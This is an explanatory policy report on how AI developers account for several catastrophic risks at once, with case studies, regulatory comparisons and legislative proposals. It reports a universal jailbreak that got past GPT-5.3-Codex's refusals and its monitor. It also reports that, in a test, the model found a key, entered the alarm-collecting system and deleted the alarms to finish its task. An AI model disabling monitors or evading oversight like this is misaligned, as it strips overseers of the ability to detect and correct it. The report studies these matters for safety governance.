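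The safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex show how easily someone could mistake dependent safeguards for independent ones. OpenAI used a fast classifier to identify conversations about cybersecurity, then a slower model to check those conversations for danger. The classifier caught at least 90% of the relevant material, and the slower model caught 88.8% of dangerous answers in a deliberately difficult test. Because the slower model checked only what the classifier passed on, a dangerous answer escaped if either of them missed it. If the two figures applied to the same traffic, about 20% of dangerous answers would escape, not the 1% or so that a reader would calculate by treating the two steps as independent layers.

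The account bans depended partly on the same screening. OpenAI argued that anyone who jailbroke the model would still face detection and enforcement, but the slower model's flags were among the main triggers for reviewing an account. An attacker who fooled the slower model might therefore avoid both the block and the ban. OpenAI did use other signals, and an attacker who needed many attempts would probably trigger some flags before succeeding.

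The UK AI Security Institute tested the model and the screening together. In about ten hours, the institute developed a universal jailbreak that needed only one message from the user and got past both the model's own refusals and the monitor behind them. With up to 200 tries at each request, the jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests.

A single fault can also weaken safeguards in more than one risk category. OpenAI modelled its cyber screening on the two-step system it had built against biological misuse, so a flaw in the design could affect both. Reusing safeguards between deployments, as OpenAI expects to do, is efficient and puts well-tested protections to wider use, but someone who learns to beat one safeguard may then be able to beat several. Theft of Cedar's weights would defeat the hosted protections against all three dangers at once.

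### Using one ability to defeat another protection

OpenAI describes a more direct connection in its framework. A model that combined strong cyber skills with the ability to work alone for long periods might get around sandboxes and monitoring, and compromise the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". Crossing the cyber threshold could therefore also increase the biological risk, because the same monitors may protect against both.

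GPT-5.3-Codex did something like this in a test where OpenAI asked it to break into a simulated network without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, which was meant to stop it from finishing. But it found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that collected the alarms, deleted them, and finished the task. After the testers closed this gap, it kept trying similar approaches without success. The model had been told to attack, so the test is weak evidence about whether it would do the same to OpenAI, but it does show that the model could find and disable a monitor without being told how to reach it.

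Suppose Cedar's hacking ability raises the failure rate of one protective layer from 10% to 50%. The chance that both layers fail then rises from 1% to 5%, and the biological risk rises from 0.4% to 2%, even though Cedar's score on a biology test stays the same.

A malicious user could also exploit the connection. Someone whom Cedar's developer would never approve for its biology programme could use Cedar to steal a password from an approved laboratory, then pose as one of its staff to ask biological questions. They would gain access even if the vetting worked as designed.

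### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The most important public argument about this kind of combination concerned one row of a table in OpenAI's framework. That row requires a model rated High for cyberattacks to have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards protect OpenAI and others from the model itself rather than from its users.

The description of the risk, in a neighbouring column of the same row, gives two reasons for concern. The model could help criminals attack on a larger scale, and "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy it could bypass OpenAI's own controls. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a severe attack from beginning to end without human direction. The autonomy condition appears in this description but not in the list of required safeguards.

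OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cyberattacks. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model belonged in that category, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's warning tests.

OpenAI did not claim that its misalignment safeguards met the required standard. It had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex, its programming tool, for five months, but only after the activity had happened. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. Instead, it said it had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy as well as High cyber ability. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

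The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the group also argued OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

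OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the model had gone through its full testing and governance process, and that indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, showed the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the rule didn't look ambiguous to him. He later made a similar criticism after the Hugging Face attack.

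OpenAI's reading, that the requirement applies only to models with enough autonomy, is reasonable given the requirement's purpose. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from escaping control, and a model that loses track of its plan after an hour probably can't do that. But the requirement as written doesn't mention autonomy, and OpenAI could have included that condition.

Another part of the framework counts more heavily against OpenAI. Its appendix on misaligned models lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as a claim developers can use to *satisfy* the requirement for safeguards. They support the claim with autonomy tests showing that the model can't act alone in the way the threat model describes. If the requirement applied only to autonomous models, this claim would have little use for a cyber model, because any model it was true of would already be exempt. The more natural reading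 is that every model rated High for cyberattacks needs a case, which can be short if the model doesn't have much autonomy.

On that reading, OpenAI could have complied by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. But OpenAI said it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy and no settled thresholds for them, so it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks using a computer's command line. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, gives the model's score on version 2.0 of that benchmark as 77.3%, up from 64% for its predecessor. Without a threshold, we can't tell whether that score is low enough to be reassuring.

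The other evidence on autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI cited results that suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy" when arguing that the model might be High for cyberattacks. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test by Irregular that required it to plan and carry out attacks in several stages. When it stopped before solving one of Irregular's other challenges, it was often because it had asked for hints or given up. A fair reader could doubt that the model met the framework's demanding definition of autonomy, but would find it harder to rule out.

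The LessWrong review's argument against OpenAI seems to be the best one, because it works even if OpenAI's interpretation is right. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks because it couldn't rule out that level of ability. It couldn't rule out long-range autonomy either, so by the same logic it should have assumed that the model had it. Instead, OpenAI applied more safeguards when it was unsure about cyber ability and fewer when it was unsure about autonomy. The review also acknowledges that criticising OpenAI is awkward, because the company was in trouble partly for making a good commitment and being honest about not having the safeguards in place.

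A month later, OpenAI took the same position on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It again relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, but also cited some evidence from real use. While monitoring GPT-5.3-Codex internally, it had seen the model struggle to stay coherent and keep pursuing a goal. This supports OpenAI's judgement about GPT-5.3-Codex, although the company hadn't cited it in that model's system card.

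The question came up again in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Midas Project's founder told Nolan that the models responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. Those models were different from GPT-5.3-Codex and more capable, so the attack doesn't prove that it had the same ability five months earlier. But the attack does show that OpenAI had little time to develop the tests it lacked in February. If a developer waits for clear evidence of autonomy before building the safeguards, that evidence may come from an incident.

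No public ruling has settled the dispute. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February. OpenAI had promised to clarify its meaning in a later version of the framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described the rewrite in August, but it wasn't ready when OpenAI released Astra.

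In practice, OpenAI has moved closer to its critics' position. For Astra, it strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions from both misuse and misalignment. By November, it was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model could use tools, whether or not the model had long-range autonomy. If it had done that in February, it would have had a much better answer to the complaint.

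### What the frameworks say about combined risk

None of the five companies' frameworks sets a numerical limit on a model's total risk across categories. They also don't reduce the credit a mitigation earns when a model crosses a second threshold, or limit how many crossed thresholds a company can offset with mitigations.

OpenAI's framework comes closest to addressing the connections between risks. Besides the row on cyberattacks, it has a research category called "Undermining Safeguards", for models that deceive their overseers, collude with the systems that monitor them, or plant weaknesses in safety code. If OpenAI finds such behaviour in a model rated High or Critical in any category, the argument for that model's safeguards must hold up despite it. This is a sensible rule for cases where one ability defeats the safeguards against another, but it doesn't cover how to add up the risks.

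OpenAI's staff could still add up the risks. A Safeguards Report has to assess the residual risk of severe harm from a deployment, and its writers could give a single figure for all the dangers. The November review of whether the "combined protections" are sufficient could include one too. Anthropic discusses several dangers in each Risk Report, and xAI's requirement that systemic risks be acceptable could cover their total. But a company could assess each danger separately and never calculate the total without breaking any of these rules.

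### Exceptions in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight

Other industries have had to decide what to do when several departures from the normal rules apply at once. Strictly, most of these are exceptions and not offsets, because the operator is running equipment that doesn't meet the usual requirement, but the problem of adding them together is much the same.

An airliner can legally fly with some of its equipment broken. For each type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a master minimum equipment list, which sets out what can be broken and under what conditions. A typical entry allows a flight with one engine's generator broken only if the generator on the auxiliary power unit runs throughout the flight. Most entries also have a repair deadline, commonly three, ten or 120 days.

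In its standard preamble to these lists, the FAA requires the airline to consider how several broken items affect one another, how much work they create for the crew, and what would happen if something else failed during the flight. The FAA doesn't set a general maximum number of broken items. A simple count would be a poor guide, since two faults in the cabin lighting may matter less than one in the electrical system.

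The FAA comes closer to counting when exterior parts, such as small covers and seals, are missing. Under the standard terms of a Configuration Deviation List, an aircraft can generally have only one part missing from any one system unless the list permits a particular combination. The performance penalties are added together. Up to three parts whose effect is negligible can be missing without a penalty, but if more are missing, the airline has to reduce the aircraft's permitted weight for each one. Regulators can do this because engineers know how a missing cover affects an aircraft, whereas nobody can yet work out the penalty for crossing a second AI threshold in the same way.

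The nuclear industry adds up the risks themselves. Regulatory Guide 1.174 (revision 3, 2018) explains how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission judges a plant owner's request for a change that would increase risk. The Commission measures risk mainly by the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core.

| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | How the commission treats the request |
|---|---|
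| More than 1 in 100,000 | It would not normally consider the change |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | It considers the change if the reactor's total risk is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| Less than 1 in a million | It considers the change even without a calculated total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000, in which case the owner should look for ways to reduce it |

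For a large early release of radioactive material, the corresponding figures are ten times lower. The commission also considers the cumulative effect of earlier changes. Otherwise, an owner could make ten requests that each added slightly less than one in a million and together added almost one in 100,000.

In addition to the numbers, the owner must show that the plant keeps adequate defences against common-cause failure and doesn't rely too heavily on procedures to make up for weaker equipment. When an owner asks for several changes together, the commission looks at each one as well as the total, because it doesn't want many small improvements to offset one large new danger. An AI developer that tried to offset a serious cyber risk by slightly improving its biology filter would fail that test.

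NASA's experience shows what can happen without this discipline. Each joint in the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters had two rubber O-rings, the second meant to hold if the first failed. In 1982 NASA concluded that it couldn't count on the second, because the joint could open slightly under pressure and leave both rings unable to seal. It reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup and, in March 1983, approved a waiver that let the shuttle keep flying.

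After finding more damage to the seals in 1985, NASA imposed a constraint on launches. The manager of the booster project then waived it for flight after flight, including Challenger's last. On a cold morning in January 1986, both rings in one joint failed, and seven people died. A presidential commission found that no system had required every level of management to consider such constraints and waivers. Its 1986 report concluded that the waivers appeared to have come at the expense of safety.

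Seventeen years later, Columbia broke up on its return to Earth after a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. NASA had become used to foam coming off the fuel tank and treated it mainly as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report also found that 3,233 of the 4,222 items in the shuttle programme's most critical classes had waivers, and that more than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

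The waivers as a whole didn't cause the loss of Columbia, and a machine as complicated as the shuttle was bound to need many. But with 3,233 exceptions, many of them old, it is hard to believe anybody knew the total risk. The board recommended an independent technical authority with sole power to grant waivers to technical standards, so that the managers responsible for the launch schedule would no longer approve their own exceptions.

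### Four possible rules

The table applies four possible rules for limiting offsets to Cedar's numbers. In each case, the developer keeps its limit of 0.5% for each danger and adds one of the rules. The last column uses the corrected estimates of 2.1% for each danger, which account for the faults that the protective layers share.

| Additional rule | Cedar at 0.4% for each danger | Cedar at 2.1% for each danger |
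|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | Fails, if the developer knows about the shared faults |
| Total residual risk of no more than 1% | Fails, at 1.2% | Fails, at about 6.2% |
| No double credit for mitigations with shared faults | Passes | Fails, because the rule requires the corrected estimate |
| More independent review for each further crossing | Passes unless reviewers object | Fails if reviewers find the shared faults |
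| A fixed stop at three thresholds | Fails | Fails |

The simplest way to handle risks that add up is to cap their total. To get below 1%, Cedar's developer could reduce each risk to about 0.33% or cut one of them from 0.4% to 0.2%, so it could focus on whichever risk is easiest to reduce. Crossing a third threshold also wouldn't count against a model under the cap if its mitigations there worked extremely well.

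But the cap is reliable only if the risk estimates are. If the developer wrongly assumed that its layers were independent and improved them until the calculated total was 0.9%, it would release a model whose true risk was several times higher. The cap also doesn't account for some harms being worse than others, so a version for real use would need to weight them or set a lower limit for the most severe. The nuclear commission can apply its limits because plant owners have decades of data on pumps and valves, and it still doesn't rely on the numbers alone.

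A rule against double credit deals with the faults that a cap can miss. If a shared classifier stops 90% of both biological and cyber requests, it reduces both risks, so the strictest form of the rule, which would let the developer count it against only one, goes too far. But the developer shouldn't multiply the failure rates of two layers as if they were independent when the same trick defeats both.

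A better version would therefore require evidence that the layers fail independently before a developer could multiply their failure rates. A red team could attack the layers together and record how often a jailbreak that beats one also beats the other. Until then, the developer would count only the better layer. For Cedar, the assumed combined failure rate would be 10% instead of 1%, which gives the developer a strong reason to run the test. If the result was 5.3%, Cedar would still fail, but the developer would know how much of the problem came from shared faults and could build a layer that works differently.

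This rule doesn't limit the sum of the risks. If Cedar's layers turned out to be fully independent, each risk really would be 0.4%, and the model would pass with a total of 1.2%. So a developer would need the cap as well.

Additional independent review is easier to introduce because it doesn't require anyone to agree on a number. Cedar's developer might need one outside reviewer for its first crossing, two for the second and three for the third. If each reviewer had a 50% chance of noticing the shared faults and they worked independently, at least one of three reviewers would notice them 87.5% of the time. But reviewers can have common-cause failures too. Three experts who use the same jailbreaks and read the same summary from the company may be little better than one.

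Extra review might have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's own experts confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but the tests they used had no agreed threshold. An outside reviewer with access to the framework could have asked what score would have changed the experts' minds. The review would have been much more useful if OpenAI had needed the reviewer's approval. The Columbia board wanted its independent authority to have that power.

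The crudest rule is to block any model that crosses a fixed number of thresholds. Blocking at three would stop Cedar even if better mitigations reduced each of its risks to 0.01%, for a total of 0.03%. It would allow a model that crossed two thresholds with a risk of 0.49% at each, although its total would be nearly 1%. Blocking at two would have stopped GPT-5.3-Codex, Astra and all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the cheapest. There may be a case for stopping all of those, but crossing two thresholds is not enough reason by itself.

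Stopping at a particular *combination* of capabilities is easier to defend. Cyber skill and long-range autonomy are worse together because a model with both might be able to disable the protections against other risks. For such a model, evidence from monitors it could tamper with should count for less. The developer could require strong containment that doesn't depend on those monitors, and stop if it can't provide that containment.

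The February dispute shows how such a rule can fail. If a stop applies only to models with both abilities, and the developer has no good test for one of them, the stop may never apply. The rule should therefore treat an ability as present until the developer can rule it out, as OpenAI already does with its cyber threshold. This would sometimes hold back a harmless model, but it would also give developers a reason to build the missing test before they need it.

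Of the four, the cap and the rule on shared faults do the most to correct an error in the arithmetic, and they work best together. Under both, mitigations that are independent and effective would keep their full value, however many thresholds the model had crossed. Extra review and a stop at dangerous combinations are useful mainly because the estimates may be wrong in ways the developer hasn't noticed.

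### Is it arbitrary to count categories?

One objection is that the number of coinciding risks depends partly on how a company defines its categories. The company can split one risk into two, or combine two into one, without changing how dangerous the model is.

OpenAI's categories show that this is a real problem. Its 2023 framework tracked "model autonomy", which OpenAI split in 2025 into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and the ability to replicate and survive without human help. Of the three, it kept only self-improvement as a fully tracked category and made the other two subjects for research. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. OpenAI had reasons for each change, but a rule that counted tracked categories could have led to a different decision about the same model after the revision.

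This is a strong objection to a fixed stop at two or three thresholds, since a company could avoid the stop by merging categories. It is a weaker objection to extra review. If an arbitrary division leads to one review too many, the company loses some time and money but keeps the model. An outsider can also check a company's count of crossed thresholds much more easily than its claim that a risk is 0.4%.

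The objection doesn't affect a cap on total risk, because dividing a risk into categories doesn't change the total. If a developer splits a combined biological and chemical risk of 0.8% a year into a biological risk of 0.4% and a chemical risk of 0.4%, the sum is still 0.8%. The objection doesn't affect the rule on shared faults either, because whether one jailbreak gets past two filters doesn't depend on how the developer labels the risks.

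Separate limits for each danger are more vulnerable to this problem than a cap is, even though they might seem to avoid counting. Under a limit of 0.5% for each category, the model with a combined risk of 0.8% fails, but it passes after the split because each of the two categories is under the limit. A developer could check its rule for this weakness by regrouping the dangers and repeating the assessment. If the model passes under one grouping and fails under another, the developer should set a limit on the total risk before relying on the result.

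## What does the law require before such a model is deployed?

California and New York mainly require the developer of a new AI model to publish its own framework and follow it, and neither state limits how much risk the model may pose. The European Union comes closer to setting a standard for release. A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict or recall the model if it disagrees.

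### California's rule: keep your own promises

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

*California § 22757.12* (Counsel Stack, 2025) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies, and how it reviews whether those mitigations are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The state doesn't set the thresholds or define "adequate".

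The Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of people killed or seriously injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would therefore meet SB 53's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

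When the company releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report covering the results of its risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators, and the steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as this report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). For models in internal use, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months. Neither document requires the state's approval.

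Suppose Alder's developer has put the pass mark from the earlier example in its framework, so Alder passes only if twenty specialists with two months and full access fail to get workable instructions for a weapon. If they succeed and Alder is released anyway, the developer has broken the law, even if nobody is hurt. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

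Telling the public that Alder had passed would be another violation. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework or about catastrophic risk from its models. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the ban doesn't cover a statement that was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. This exemption could matter in a dispute over an ambiguous rule, such as the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. But it applies only to statements, so a company's honest misreading of its framework wouldn't necessarily excuse a failure to follow it.

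### What California leaves to the developer

If Alder's framework required only "appropriate" protections, the Attorney General would have to prove that the protections were inappropriate by a standard the developer had never defined. So a company that writes exact rules takes on more legal risk than one that writes vague rules, even though exact rules are more useful to everyone else.

The developer can also amend a strict framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, but the state doesn't judge whether the justification is sound. Alder's developer could cut the test from twenty specialists to five, release the model a week later and explain the change two weeks after that. Anthropic's promise to publish a new policy by the day it takes effect is stricter. SB 53 also would not have prevented Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to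 pause, because the law regulates only how a company discloses a change.

It may also be unclear which promises the law covers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that a company will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". There are innocent reasons for having two documents, including the law's much lower bar for what counts as a catastrophe. But if only the compliance document counts as the company's legal framework, a promise made only in the Responsible Scaling Policy is much harder to enforce. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both documents.

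SB 53 is still useful because employees and critics can now point to a legal duty when a developer ignores its framework. Before 2026, the developer risked only embarrassment. The law also requires developers to record in writing any decision to weaken their rules.

### New York's deleted ban

New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025 as part of the original RAISE Act. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

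That standard applied to the release itself. A court could have asked whether Alder, with its mitigations, posed an unreasonable risk, and the developer couldn't have defended itself merely by showing that it had followed its own permissive framework. The Act set no numerical limit, so lawyers would have argued over whether an annual risk of one in 250,000 was reasonable, but somebody outside the company would have decided.

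The ban never took effect. The governor signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed the requirement for a yearly independent audit. It also removed the ban, so a release that poses an unreasonable risk will not break the Act for that reason alone. When the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to report serious incidents and have a framework that they review at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

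Illinois's SB 315 also relies on the developer's own framework, but it adds independent audits from 2028. An auditor could discover that Alder's twenty specialists had only three weeks, or that the developer left out the two who succeeded. Outsiders would struggle to learn either fact from a system card. But audits don't replace the ban that New York deleted. If the framework lets the developer accept a high risk, an auditor can confirm that the developer followed it without making the model any safer.

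### Europe's test of acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives them a detailed way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Meta must still obey the Act and use other adequate means to show that it does.

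The safety and security chapter requires a signatory to first identify the systemic risks from its model. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation for the EU, even though it stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework in 2025.

The signatory then analyses each risk, using tests of the model, threat models and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also set acceptance criteria, which for the four compulsory risks are measurable tiers defined at least partly by the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached, so that the signatory describes the next level of danger before the model reaches it.

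The signatory then makes its decision by applying its criteria with a safety margin. The margin allows for the possibility that the model may become more capable after the assessment, that the tests may have missed some of its ability, and that people may get around the mitigations. Birch would fail because its average estimated risk equalled its developer's ceiling of 1.5%, which leaves no margin. But the code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so two signatories could disagree about whether 1.4% was low enough.

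A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. xAI's framework has almost the same rule. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must reduce them before proceeding. Depending on the case, it must hold the model back, restrict its release, or withdraw or recall a model already on sale. It then adds mitigations and repeats the assessment. The EU has therefore also chosen a trigger for further mitigation rather than a fixed stop, since a model that fails the assessment can pass later with better protections.

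### Other models and combined risks

A developer can save some work under the code by showing that its model is at least as safe as an existing one. For example, the developer may not need independent outside evaluators. Suppose Alder's developer builds a cheaper version that scores no higher than Alder on the relevant tests, creates no new route to harm and has no other difference likely to raise the risk. If Alder has been through the full process and its risks were acceptable, the developer can rely on Alder as a "safe reference model".

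The developer must know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, and it can't use a model that it has good reason to think is unacceptably risky, so a careless rival's model would be a poor reference. Under the developers' own marginal-risk clauses, by contrast, a rival's weak protections can justify weakening one's own. The code is more lenient toward older models. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the process, unless there are reasonable grounds to doubt its safety.

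A signatory to the code must determine that each systemic risk is acceptable and that the overall systemic risk is too. Cedar's developer, which accepted a 0.4% yearly risk in each of three categories, would therefore also have to show that the total yearly risk of up to 1.2% is acceptable. But the code sets no ceiling for the total and gives no method for adding risks of different kinds or for handling a jailbreak that defeats several protections. None of the five companies' frameworks clearly requires a judgement about overall risk.

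### What the Commission can do

The signatory explains its decision in a Model Report, which it generally sends to the Commission's AI Office by the time it releases the model. It has to justify its finding that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions that would invalidate this justification. The second requirement addresses a weakness in some of the companies' own reports, which don't make clear what evidence would oblige the developer to withdraw a model. If Alder's developer had written that its argument depends on jailbreaks taking experts at least seven hours, it would clearly have to reconsider its decision after a jailbreak that took ten minutes.

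The Act's duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model, if necessary with access to the source code. It can require a developer to add mitigations when an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with California's $1 million.

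These powers mostly apply after release. The Commission doesn't license models, so Alder could be on sale for weeks before officials finished reading its report, and a recall couldn't retrieve weights that had already been published. The Act also generally excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, such as the one involved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

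The developer still writes the first version of the standard, as in California, but a European regulator can reject it. If Birch's developer set its ceiling at 5%, it could truthfully report that even an unmitigated Birch was within the limit. California could act only if the company broke its framework or misled people about it. The Commission could decide that 5% wasn't acceptable and order the company to reduce the risk, although it would have to defend that decision without a numerical limit in the law to cite.

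### OpenAI's and Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that developers should have to earn the right to build more capable models, and OpenAI proposed the same a few hours later.

OpenAI proposed shared thresholds, each with its own demonstration of safeguards. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wanted developers to agree on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold, Anews reports. Common thresholds would fix one defect of the present system, which is that each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them.

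OpenAI doesn't say who would judge developers' demonstrations. InfoCom notes that the proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have. If developers judged their own demonstrations, the main change from today would be common wording. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could judge them instead, but its members would be judging one another's products.

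It could be difficult even to determine whether a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI prefers to measure capability mainly by perplexity, and has published its models' progress on that measure. According to InfoCom, the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Pachocki accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Two companies could therefore disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold, even before considering its safeguards. In a post that Gupta quotes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Sam Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and said that "the details will matter a lot".

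*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is clearer about who would judge. It outlines legislation for companies at or near the frontier, under which government agencies or government-licensed third parties would carry out tests and audits. The legislation rests on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a link between capability and safety standards.

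Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out two grounds on which the authorities would be able to stop a model. They could block its release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. They could also block its training or deployment if it reached a certain capability level without meeting the safety and security standards for that level. The second ground would probably be easier to apply to Alder, because a regulator would only have to show that the model had failed a required test, rather than estimate the chance of an attack.

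The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and regulators could extend the wait. Good mitigations wouldn't shorten it, but it would block only that one use of the model. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic is trying the idea with a wait of only 14 days, during which it may still use the model for safety and security work.

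Anthropic (2026) had already proposed some of this in its June framework for legislation, under which developers would show how they had mitigated catastrophic risks and answer to an agency with authority to act. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued for giving the government power to "block or deter" a release when the risk of catastrophe is significant. The November proposal extends this to training and use inside the company, a major change because an agency that could act only at release would have had no authority over the models that broke into Hugging Face.

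In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei also says that a company that complies with the new law should still be open to lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. So after an attack, a court could still consider whether Alder's mitigations had been good enough, even if a licensed tester had approved them. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, so New York could restore its ban.

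| Law or proposal | What the developer must show before release | Who judges it | Who could block the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | That it followed its own framework | The developer, then the Attorney General if there is a dispute | Nobody, but the Attorney General can seek a penalty |
| EU code | That each risk and the overall risk are acceptable | The developer, then the Commission | The Commission, within the EU |
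| OpenAI's proposal | Sufficient safeguards for the next shared threshold | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei's proposal | Acceptable risk, and safety standards that match the model's capability | Government agencies or licensed third parties | The authorities, including during training |

### Would an outside judge be good enough?

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think case-by-case approval is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. In an essay quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they warn that companies could continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". A licence might even make matters worse if customers and politicians stopped worrying about licensed models.

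This is the strongest criticism of Amodei's plan, because moving the decision to a regulator doesn't improve the tests. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and wouldn't treat the model's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. A government agency with three days would have had no better evidence. But a regulator could refuse to approve a model until it had better evidence, which an evaluator working by agreement with the developer can't do. A regulator therefore helps most if uncertainty counts against release. If it has to prove that a model is dangerous before it can act, poor tests will favour the developer.

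thezvi asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. Embedded evaluators are a partial answer, since they could notice what a report leaves out. The choice of evaluator matters as well. A testing firm that depends on Alder's developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator would do better to assign the testers itself and charge the developer for them.

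In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, regardless of its safeguards or any evidence that it was safe. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first.

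Congress has passed very little so far. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for legislation to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, though the White House may be unreceptive to any bill. Companies' lobbying will matter too. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI has pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. The draft would override some state laws and prevent the government from blocking a model unless the model posed an imminent catastrophic harm.

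The word "imminent" in the October draft could decide a case like Alder's. Without protections, Alder would exceed its developer's own risk limit twentyfold. Amodei's proposal would let a regulator block the model if that risk was unacceptable. Under the October draft, the developer could argue that no attack was imminent, which would probably be true until somebody started to plan one.
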